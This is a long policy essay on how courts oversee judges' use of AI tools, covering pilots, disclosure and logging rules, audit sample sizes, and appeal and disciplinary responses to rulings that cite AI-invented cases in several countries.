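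The UK government announced tests of AI in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. The Ministry of Justice will test AI assistants in controlled settings before any rollout, according to Bicer (2026), in *UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog*. The main figure in Bicer's report is an estimate that a transcription tool could save probation officers the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days a year, but this is a forecast for a different service and does not measure accuracy in court. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked for an independent assessment of the test results, according to a Ukrainian news site, bzh.life, in *Королівський суд Британії почав розглядати справи за допомогою штучного інтелекту*. Independence matters because the ministry wants to reduce a backlog of more than 80,000 cases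 and so has an interest in a favourable result.

Italy's judicial council has been more open about the failures it found in Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant that the Ministry of Justice provides to judges. The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Copilot tended to give definitive answers instead of indicating what it had been unable to find, and filled gaps with "inferences not supported by documentary evidence". Even without an error rate, judges can use this finding to decide what to check, such as whether documents support every entry in a seemingly complete list of someone's properties. The council concluded that judges need AI designed specifically for their work.

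### Records that let an outsider check the judge

After a tool enters use, someone outside the judge's chambers may want to know whether the judge really checked an output. A signature does not answer that. Four kinds of record can help:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The output as the judge saw it | Whether it was wrong, and whether the error reached the ruling | Whether the judge relied on it |
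| Time spent and pages opened | That the judge did not open a cited page on screen | Whether the judge read it on paper, or read it carefully |
| Changes to the output | Which errors the judge corrected | Whether the judge checked the parts left unchanged |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Why the judge departed from the tool | Why the judge accepted other findings |

The Philippine framework requires the first of these and part of the rest. Judges and staff who use AI to prepare a court document must disclose that use in plain language, even if it was only for proofreading. Olegario's *Supreme Court Sets Governance Framework for Responsible Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence* lists the disclosure's minimum contents: the tool and its version, the purpose, the extent of use, the degree of human control, confirmation that the user has kept the output, compliance with the framework,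 and a statement that the user is responsible.

The saved output is the most valuable item on this list because an investigator can compare it with the ruling to see what the judge changed, without relying on anyone's memory. The version number also matters, because a vendor may replace the underlying model and a pilot's results may no longer apply. The "degree of human control", by contrast, is the judge's own description. A judge who skimmed a summary and one who compared it line by line with the transcript could both write that they had reviewed it fully.

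Disclosure also helps the parties check a ruling. If the ruling states that AI summarised the medical reports, the losing party's lawyer knows to reread those reports and look for anything the summary left out. It is less clear whether the lawyer could demand the saved output, which the user keeps "for possible inquiry or review", in Olegario's words.

In Brazil, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's system has to log the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. An automatic log is more reliable than a declaration, which a busy judge may forget to make. But the log can cover only tools connected to the court's system, which excludes a chatbot on a judge's own phone. The losing party may also never learn that the log exists.

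### Whether logs threaten independence

The case for detailed logs is strongest where judges approve many similar findings and the losing side rarely appears. Without logs, a court cannot distinguish a judge who opens the evidence from one who accepts 80 findings in a morning without opening it. Logs can also protect judges. If 30 judges correct the same finding in the same week, the program is probably at fault, and the court can warn everyone else.

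Judges have good reasons to worry about prompt logs, however. A log could show that a judge looked for grounds to reject a claim before deciding to allow it, and the losing party might present that ordinary change of mind as bias. Courts keep deliberations confidential partly so that judges can test ideas that turn out to be wrong.

Judges may also start to go along with the tool. If they can accept a finding with one click but must explain a rejection in writing, they would be more tempted to accept after 50 files, particularly if a court president with influence over promotions sees a monthly list of overrides. The log would then increase the automation bias it was supposed to reveal. A court could reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason in a random selection of cases, whether the judge accepted or rejected the finding.

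A saved output shows what the program wrote but reveals little about the judge's thinking, so there is a strong case for keeping it in every file. Reading times and prompts reveal much more. A court could pool reading times without names and still learn, for example, that judges typically spend 12 seconds on findings that take two minutes to verify. It could then reduce caseloads or redesign the screen without accusing anyone.

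A litigant cannot learn from pooled data whether the judge in their case opened the decisive page. Someone has to look at the individual log, and a higher court seems a safer choice for this than a court president or a ministry. Even then, time on screen is weak evidence of whether the judge read the page. A judge may have already read the file on paper, and a judge who knows about the timer can leave a page open without reading it.

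Keeping a log can also be voluntary. In August 2026, Leonen encouraged Philippine judges and lawyers to keep one, according to Daily Tribune's *Leonen: AI cannot duplicate human intelligence* (2026). A private log may help a judge notice which mistakes a tool keeps making, and it poses little threat to judicial independence. But if a judge doesn't keep a log, outsiders have none to check.

### How many rulings an audit has to examine

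A court can also test the results directly by taking a random sample of approved rulings and having someone reread the files. Suppose 4% of the rulings hide a serious defect, which is the share that the Los Angeles audit found in debt judgments. The chance that any one ruling is sound is 0.96, so the chance of finding at least one defect in a sample of n rulings is:

1 − 0.96ⁿ

For n = 74, this gives 1 − 0.049, or about 95%. If each file takes 14 minutes, as in Los Angeles, one reviewer can finish the sample in just over 17 hours. A court that believes its rulings are free of serious defects can therefore test that belief with little staff time.

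A sample of 74 rulings is too small to show how common the defects are. It would contain about three defective rulings on average, but chance could easily produce one or six. If the auditors find exactly three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 11%. A clean sample would not prove much either, because if the true rate were 2%, about 22% of such samples would contain no defects.

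To estimate a proportion p to within a margin of e, with 95% confidence, auditors need roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

With p = 0.04 and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 1,475, or 20 times as many files. The auditors would expect to find 59 defects, and the actual count would usually fall within 15 of that number, so they could put the rate between about 3% and 5%. The work would take about 350 hours, or nearly nine weeks for one full-time reviewer. A margin of two points would need only about 370 files, because halving the margin quadruples the required sample.

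Courts will often want to know whether a new tool has reduced the number of defects, which is harder to establish. Auditors would need about 1,140 rulings from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%. A small pilot that finds no increase in errors may therefore have had little chance of detecting one.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to rank judges by such audits, because a court president who disciplined the judge with the most defects could mostly be punishing bad luck. If ten equally careful judges each had a true defect rate of 4%, and auditors read 74 rulings by each, the lowest count might be zero or one and the highest five or six.

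These calculations assume that the auditors catch every defect. If they catch only 80%, they need to check 93 files instead of 74 for the same chance of finding a defect. Like judges, they should read the file before the AI output. Williams points out that they can find omissions only by redoing the work.

Williams also doubts that we can learn much about generated text from statistics, because each document is a single piece of writing, not a member of a fixed set. That is a fair reason not to apply an average error rate to a particular memo. But the rulings a court issued last year are a fixed set, and auditors can count the defective ones if they agree on what a defect is. Counting works for defects such as a missing payment date, but much less well for custody rulings, where two careful readers might disagree about whether the judge gave a grandmother's testimony enough weight.

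### Who can withdraw a tool

An audit is of little use unless someone has to act on a bad result. In the Philippines, courts should not use a tool if the evidence shows that it probably violates people's rights. The full court authorises every tool, so it can presumably withdraw permission too. In Brazil, a court that cannot remove a discriminatory bias from a tool must stop using it. In England and Wales, the steering group provides a route for raising concerns, and the position statement includes a commitment to keep the judiciary's approach under review.

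These rules make it easier to stop a plainly harmful tool than a mediocre one. Neither Batapa-Sigue nor Olegario mentions a minimum accuracy for tools in the Philippines, and the published accounts of the English statement do not mention one either. It would be better to set a limit on errors before a pilot begins. Otherwise, if a summarising tool turned out to omit an important fact from 3% of witness statements, officials would have to decide whether that was acceptable after the court had paid for the tool and staff had come to depend on it.

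Withdrawing a tool does not correct the rulings it has already affected. Suppose an update in March made a program misread handwritten dates, and the court noticed in June. If judges had recorded which version they used and kept its outputs, staff could list the affected cases and reread them. Otherwise, the court would have to reopen every case from those months or rely on the parties to notice the errors.

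### What bodies outside the courts can do

Several outside bodies publish advice on approving, testing and monitoring AI tools, but most of them have no power to stop a court from using one. UNESCO issued its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* in December 2025. They do not bind any court, but a court can make such advice binding by adopting it. The Philippine Supreme Court names the guidelines among the models for its own framework, which is mandatory, according to *Governance Framework on the Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence*, an entry in a catalogue of public AI policies at Uniandes, a Colombian university.

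The Council of Europe's CEPEJ recommends that courts introduce generative AI in phases, with pilots, measurements and the ability to reverse course. Reversing course depends partly on procurement, because a court cannot easily abandon a vendor's program if the vendor holds the only searchable copy of its case files. CEPEJ wants the public authority that runs the courts' technology to keep exclusive control of data and infrastructure. CEPEJ also collects information on the AI tools that European courts use and summarises it in an annual Council of Europe report. The report helps researchers and lawyers learn which tools exist, but a tool's inclusion does not mean it has been tested.

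The Consultative Council of European Judges, an international advisory body, gathered national replies for an opinion on AI in judicial decision-making and published them in March 2026 as *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire*. In Canada, *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Courts to Enhance Court Operations*, from the Action Committee that supports the modernisation of courts, advises courts to account for the risks before they adopt AI.

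A law reform commission can study a question for longer than a busy court can, but the court can choose which of the commission's recommendations to accept. The Supreme Court of Victoria, for example, adopted only part of the ban on AI in decision-making that the state's commission had recommended.

Universities have done the most to produce evidence. University researchers ran the trials of risk scores in Wisconsin and of JudgeGPT in Pakistan, and found the defective debt judgments in Los Angeles. They can publish results that embarrass a court or a vendor, which an internal committee may hesitate to do. But they usually need a court's cooperation to see confidential files, and a court that dislikes the first findings can refuse a second study. Researchers who helped build a tool, as in Los Angeles and Pakistan, also have a stake in its success.

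Regulators, by contrast, can give orders. Once the EU's rules on high-risk AI apply to courts, national authorities will be able to have a non-compliant tool taken out of use.

A court could give outside auditors more influence while leaving the final decision to judges. For example, it could agree in advance to suspend a tool if a university's random audit finds serious defects in more than 5% of the approved findings. The judges who authorised the tool would then have to decide in public whether to restore it, so they could not ignore a bad result.

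## How higher courts and disciplinary bodies correct unchecked use

A person who has lost a case because of unchecked AI output needs a higher court to correct the ruling, since audits only count defective rulings. Appeal courts in several countries have begun to hear such cases, mostly since 2025. They disagree about what should happen to a decision that cites a case nobody can find.

### How a ruling comes under review

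Before a higher court or disciplinary body can correct an error, someone has to notice it. *FJL v TGO* (2026), a judgment of the High Court of South Africa, describes in unusual detail how this happened. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge, meaning a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, ruled against him in December 2025, and in March 2026 ordered that the ruling take effect while the father tried to appeal. Shortly before a hearing in May, the father's lawyers gave the appeal judges a list of wrong references in the March judgment. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a law librarian and a court researcher confirmed it.

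Some references named a real case but led to a different one. Others attributed a passage to a judgment that does not contain it. The acting judge cited "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA" in five paragraphs, but the case did not exist. The acting judge also credited some references to the mother's junior barrister, who had supplied none of them.

None of this proved that the acting judge had used AI. Judge Opperman, one of the three appeal judges, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case but made no finding. An invented case is better evidence of AI use than a wrong reference, which proves little alone because ordinary slips are common. Opperman's judgment, for example, dates the same case to 2014 in one place and 2024 in another.

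The losing party also has to explain what was legally wrong with the ruling. An error of law is the easiest ground to prove, because the appeal judges only have to look up the cited case. The party can also argue that the judgment lacks the judge's own reasons, or that the hearing was unfair because the party had no chance to respond to the program's output. The hardest ground to prove is that the judge delegated the decision to a program, because the evidence is in the judge's chambers.

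### Rulings that allow AI on conditions

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had read COMPAS scores that rated Loomis a high risk, and mentioned them when explaining the sentence. Loomis argued that this was unfair because he could not check the secret formula behind the scores, they described groups of people rather than him, and they took his sex into account.

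In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

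Any report that contains a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings to the judge, including that the company keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet tested the score on Wisconsin's own population, and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The high court's judges cited an investigation by ProPublica, according to the news organisation's own article, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

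A judge can satisfy these conditions without changing much. The seriousness of an offence and a long criminal record will independently support almost any prison sentence, so an appeal court cannot tell whether the score raised a sentence from five years to six. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted trial judges to put "a meaningful process of reasoning" about the tool on the record. A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges sceptical, because they don't indicate how strong the criticisms of the tool are and most judges lack the training to work that out.

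The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. A Michigan appeals court followed the Wisconsin ruling in *People v. Younglove* (2019). But in *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a man had a right to see his complete results on the Level of Service Inventory, the older questionnaire, because he could not otherwise challenge them.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). A mother had sued a health insurer over her autistic son's treatment, including the fees it charged for his care. A labour judge hearing the appeal asked ChatGPT legal questions about the case and included the questions and answers in his judgment. The court found no breach of due process, because he had reached his decision and given legal reasons for it before consulting ChatGPT. It required judges who use generative AI to disclose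 that use, verify the answers, protect personal data, and do the reasoning and make the decision themselves.

This test depends on when the judge consulted the program, which an appeal court can rarely verify. A judge could ask ChatGPT first, write the legal reasons afterwards and place the chatbot's answers at the end. The Colombian judge printed his questions, which at least gave the higher court something to examine.

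The court ordered Colombia's judicial council to circulate the ruling. The council sent it to all judicial staff in October 2024 with a plain-language guide (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024), and issued its own guidelines on AI that December.

In its April 2025 judgment in a rent dispute, *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, the Supreme Court of Pakistan discussed AI as one possible remedy for long delays. It wrote that AI "is not, and must never become, a substitute for judicial decision-making" (quoted in The News' *AI mustn’t undermine judicial decision-making*) and recommended that the authorities write guidelines. Its order that the respondent vacate the property did not depend on these remarks, so the judgment gives judges a principle to follow but no test an appeal court could use to decide whether a judge has broken it.

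The same court's later ruling in *Abdul Salam Khan v. Bank Al-Habib* treats efficient case management with AI tools as a constitutional responsibility, according to a survey by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2026). In *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, Jamali (2025), a serving trial judge, interprets the first judgment as having opened the way for AI in Pakistan's courts. That judgment may have done more to encourage judges to use AI than to restrain them.

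### What happens to a ruling that cites invented cases

Indian courts have disagreed about whether a decision that cites fake, AI-generated judgments can stand. In August 2025, a trial court in Andhra Pradesh cited four judgments that did not exist when it rejected objections to a court-appointed commissioner's report on a disputed property. The losing side pointed this out to the state's High Court. When asked to explain, the trial judge admitted taking the citations from an AI tool in good faith. The High Court let the order stand in January 2026 because the trial judge had stated and applied the law correctly, according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*.

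Two judges of the Supreme Court of India took a much harsher view in the same case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). In a preliminary order on February 27, they declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not merely an error. They also temporarily stopped the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report.

On July 2, the same two judges of the Supreme Court of India also decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A tribunal in Mumbai had relied on six authorities when it opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. Three of the citations matched no judgment, and the other three were to real judgments that did not contain the quoted paragraphs. The bank that won said its lawyers had cited none of them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal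 tribunal listed all six in its own ruling and upheld the order without noticing the problem.

The Supreme Court set both orders aside. It held that a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law" if even "an iota" of fake precedent entered it, whether or not the fake affected the outcome. The court expressed no opinion on who should win, and the Mumbai tribunal had to start again nearly two years after its first order.

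In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reached a similar result in a different way. A woman asked to reopen her divorce because her husband had served her only by published notice, after she had moved to Texas. The trial judge refused in an order that cited two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases earlier and appears to have written the order for the judge to sign.

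Georgia's appeal judges normally presume that a trial court followed the law, especially when they have no transcript of the hearing, as in this case. The fictitious cases in the order overcame that presumption. The judges concluded they could not meaningfully review the refusal, so they cancelled it and ordered a new hearing. They did not decide who or what had put the cases there.

In *FJL v TGO*, Judges Wright and Mahosi considered only whether the acting judge's order was right. They thought it was, so they declined to discuss AI. Opperman agreed that the children should stay at their school, but held that the father was entitled to a decision based on law that exists, and so reconsidered the question using real authorities. Opperman added that the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute would have been infringed if the evidence had shown that a machine was the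 true decision-maker. Webber Wentzel, a South African law firm, notes in *The right to a human judge* that this remark does not bind later courts, but expects it to influence them.

| Court or judge | When the ruling stands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | Other factors independently support the sentence | Sentence upheld |
| Colombia's Constitutional Court | The judge had decided and given reasons before using AI | No breach of due process |
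| Andhra Pradesh High Court | The law and its application are correct | Order upheld |
| Supreme Court of India | Never, if it relies on any fake precedent | New decision by the tribunal |
| Georgia Court of Appeals | The fake cases do not prevent meaningful review | New hearing |
| Wright and Mahosi, South Africa | The order is correct | Order upheld |
| Opperman, South Africa | A fresh analysis from real law gives the same result | Order upheld |

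Suppose a judge refuses to extend a deadline and cites two real cases that fully support the refusal and one invented case. The refusal would stand under the Andhra Pradesh High Court's test but would be void under the Supreme Court of India's. Under Opperman, the question would be decided again. The Georgia ruling doesn't settle what would happen, because both authorities in the order reviewed there were fictitious.

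The remedy depends partly on what the appeal judges have in front of them. Opperman could decide the case again because the whole dispute was on paper. The Georgia judges had no record of what the husband had told the trial court about his search for his wife, so they could hardly decide whether he had searched hard enough.

Under the strict Indian rule, appeal judges do not have to guess how much a fake case influenced a colleague, and every losing party has a reason to check the citations. But the parties must go through a new hearing because of a mistake neither of them made, and a debtor who wants more time could benefit from the delay. Courts can avoid this delay by considering only whether the result was right. Parties then have little reason to check the citations in a ruling that otherwise looks sound, however, and a judge who carelessly relied on a fake case but reached the right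 result faces no consequence on appeal.

### Who noticed the mistakes

In the best-known American failures, the judges withdrew their own orders, so no appeal court had to rule. In June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company. The company's lawyers wrote to him that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of several cases, and he withdrew it the next day. In July, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law. Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from the public docket.

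Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges in October whether they had used AI, and published their explanations later that month. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against his policy and without telling him. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals turned his existing ban on generative AI into a written policy. Wingate added a second independent review and now has staff attach printed copies of the cited cases to each final draft.

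Both chambers had a review procedure, but somebody skipped it. A rule requiring judges to verify every AI output would not have helped much, since neither judge knew that AI had been used. Requiring printed copies of the cited cases is a better safeguard because nobody can print a case that does not exist, whoever wrote the draft.

In Chubut, a province of Argentina, a judge convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The appeal judges in the town of Esquel discovered for themselves that the written judgment still contained a chatbot's remark that a section was "ready to copy and paste". In October 2025, they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before another judge. They could not tell how much of the reasoning was the first judge's own, and they sent the matter to the province's highest court to examine his conduct. He had evidently not reread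 the text carefully, and without that remark, probably nobody would have discovered the chatbot's role.

| Ruling | Check that failed | Who found the error | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neals, New Jersey | Citation review before release | The company's lawyers | Opinion withdrawn; written ban in chambers |
| Wingate, Mississippi | Review of the draft before release | The state's lawyers | New order; second review |
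| Divorce order, Georgia | Judge's check of a lawyer's draft | The wife | New hearing; fine for the lawyer |
| Property order, Andhra Pradesh | Looking up four cases | The losing side | Order upheld, then Supreme Court review |
| Insolvency order, Mumbai | Looking up six authorities, twice | The company's suspended director | New decision by the tribunal |
| Robbery conviction, Chubut | Rereading the final text | Appeal judges | New trial |
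| School order, Johannesburg | Looking up the cited cases | The father's lawyers | Order upheld; referral for discipline |
| Quebec decision reported in March 2026 | Looking up the cited cases | Publicly exposed by a newspaper | Joint guidelines from four courts |

### What an appeal cannot reach

Every error in the table could be found by reading the ruling or searching for the authorities it cited. None of these cases came to light because an AI summary had left out important evidence, such as the broken street light. Such omissions may be just as common, but they leave nothing false for the other side to find, so the Supreme Court of India's rule would not cover them.

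Someone also has to bring the appeal. Few debtors sued in the Los Angeles court respond to the lawsuit, and those who don't are unlikely to check the authorities cited in the judgment. The litigants who exposed the errors in Johannesburg and Mumbai had teams of lawyers, and they had large sums of money or their children's schooling at stake.

Invented cases can survive an appeal even when the parties are well represented. The appeal tribunal in the Indian insolvency case had the six authorities before it and still upheld the order. Timing may be part of the reason, since an opponent can check a lawyer's citations before the judge relies on them, but a citation that a judge adds while writing appears only after argument has ended. The next court may also assume that a colleague has already checked it.

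Delegation is harder still to prove. Webber Wentzel explains that South African law presumes that judges honour their oath, and that a party needs strong evidence to show otherwise. The judge's drafts and prompts would be the best evidence, but the secrecy of deliberation protects them. A duty to disclose AI use would help, because an appeal court could then test the judge's own account. The firm knew of no such binding rule anywhere, though the Philippine framework of February 2026 appears to be one. According to press reports the firm cites, South Africa's unpublished draft policy would also require disclosure. But a judge who lets a program decide a case, knowing that this is forbidden, may not disclose it.

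Judges who withdraw their own orders correct the error quickly for the parties but set no precedent for later courts. Opperman searched for rulings from four countries and found no reported American case in which a judge had delegated legal reasoning to generative AI. The New Jersey and Mississippi orders may not fit that description, but they would have been useful examples of how a judge's chambers loses control of its drafts.

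### Whether reviewing the reasons is enough

Some lawyers would reply that appeal courts don't need to know which tool a judge used. Judges have long relied on drafts by clerks and lawyers, and no one can appeal merely because a clerk wrote the first version. South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that judges ordinarily account for their decisions by giving reasons. On this view, the losing party has received what they are legally entitled to if the reasons are sound and the authorities real; otherwise the appeal succeeds, whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a clerk or the judge.

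This reply keeps courts out of disputes about who wrote which paragraph and protects the secrecy of deliberation. The Georgia judges corrected the divorce order without finding out where the fictitious cases came from. Wright and Mahosi decided the school dispute in 20 short paragraphs.

Appeal works best for questions of law, which appeal judges can answer for themselves. It works much less well for findings of fact, because appeal judges usually defer to the trial judge, who saw the witnesses. Suppose a judge finds a tenant's account of a flood unconvincing, and an appeal court accepts that finding because the judge heard her speak. If the judge took the finding from a program that had processed only the transcript, the appeal court would be deferring to an impression that nobody formed, and it couldn't tell this from the written reasons.

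In sentencing and child custody, the law allows several outcomes, and appeal courts interfere only with clearly unreasonable ones. An LLM can write plausible reasons for three years in prison or for five, so the reasons show that a sentence is defensible but not that a judge weighed the alternatives. Ordinary review of the reasons is probably enough for a dispute about a filing deadline, but when a ruling depends on a witness's honesty, the losing party also needs to know whether AI helped to assess the evidence.

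### Discipline

Disciplinary bodies can act even if the ruling was right, because they assess the judge's conduct rather than the outcome. Opperman confirmed the acting judge's order but still thought there was a prima facie case of professional misconduct, because diligence includes verifying authorities. Opperman did not ask the acting judge for an explanation, because a private conversation would have been improper, and made no finding against him.

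It was unclear who should investigate. South Africa's constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. The judicial conduct committee has heard complaints about acting judges, but its powers are hard to use after a temporary appointment ends. A court can choose not to invite the lawyer back as a judge, but that leaves no public record and does not protect the lawyer's future clients. Opperman therefore decided to send the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers and keeps authority over them while they sit as judges.

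Elsewhere, lawyers have so far faced clearer penalties than judges. The Georgia appeal court fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the most it could, after finding that 11 of the 15 citations in her brief were fictitious or irrelevant. It did not penalize the trial judge who had signed the order. In its July ruling, the Supreme Court of India called it misconduct for a lawyer to cite AI-generated precedents without verifying them, but only "a serious lapse" for a judge to rely on fake ones. It told the national bar council to draft disciplinary rules for lawyers but gave no similar instruction about judges.

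A court can also try to prevent the problem by requiring lawyers to certify the drafts they give the judge. Eleven days after the Georgia appeal ruling, one trial judge in Atlanta issued the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs. A certificate makes it easier to punish a lawyer, but the judge still needs to look up the cases because the certificate itself could be wrong.

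The threat of discipline gives judges a strong reason to look up their citations, which takes little time, but also a reason to hide their use of AI. The trial judge in Andhra Pradesh admitted using an AI tool when the High Court asked. The High Court upheld the order, and a month later the Supreme Court called such reliance on AI misconduct. The next judge in that position may answer less frankly. Bans can also lead people to hide their use of AI, as Neals found when his intern used ChatGPT in secret.

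Disciplinary bodies could reduce this risk by punishing the failure to check instead of the use of AI, and by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency. They could then discipline a judge who signed a ruling without opening the authorities it cited, and would not have to prove where the text came from. This would also protect judicial independence better than punishing judges for wrong decisions, because looking up a case is a simple duty that does not depend on anyone's view of the law. This approach would be less effective against unchecked summaries, since investigators would need a record of what the judge read.
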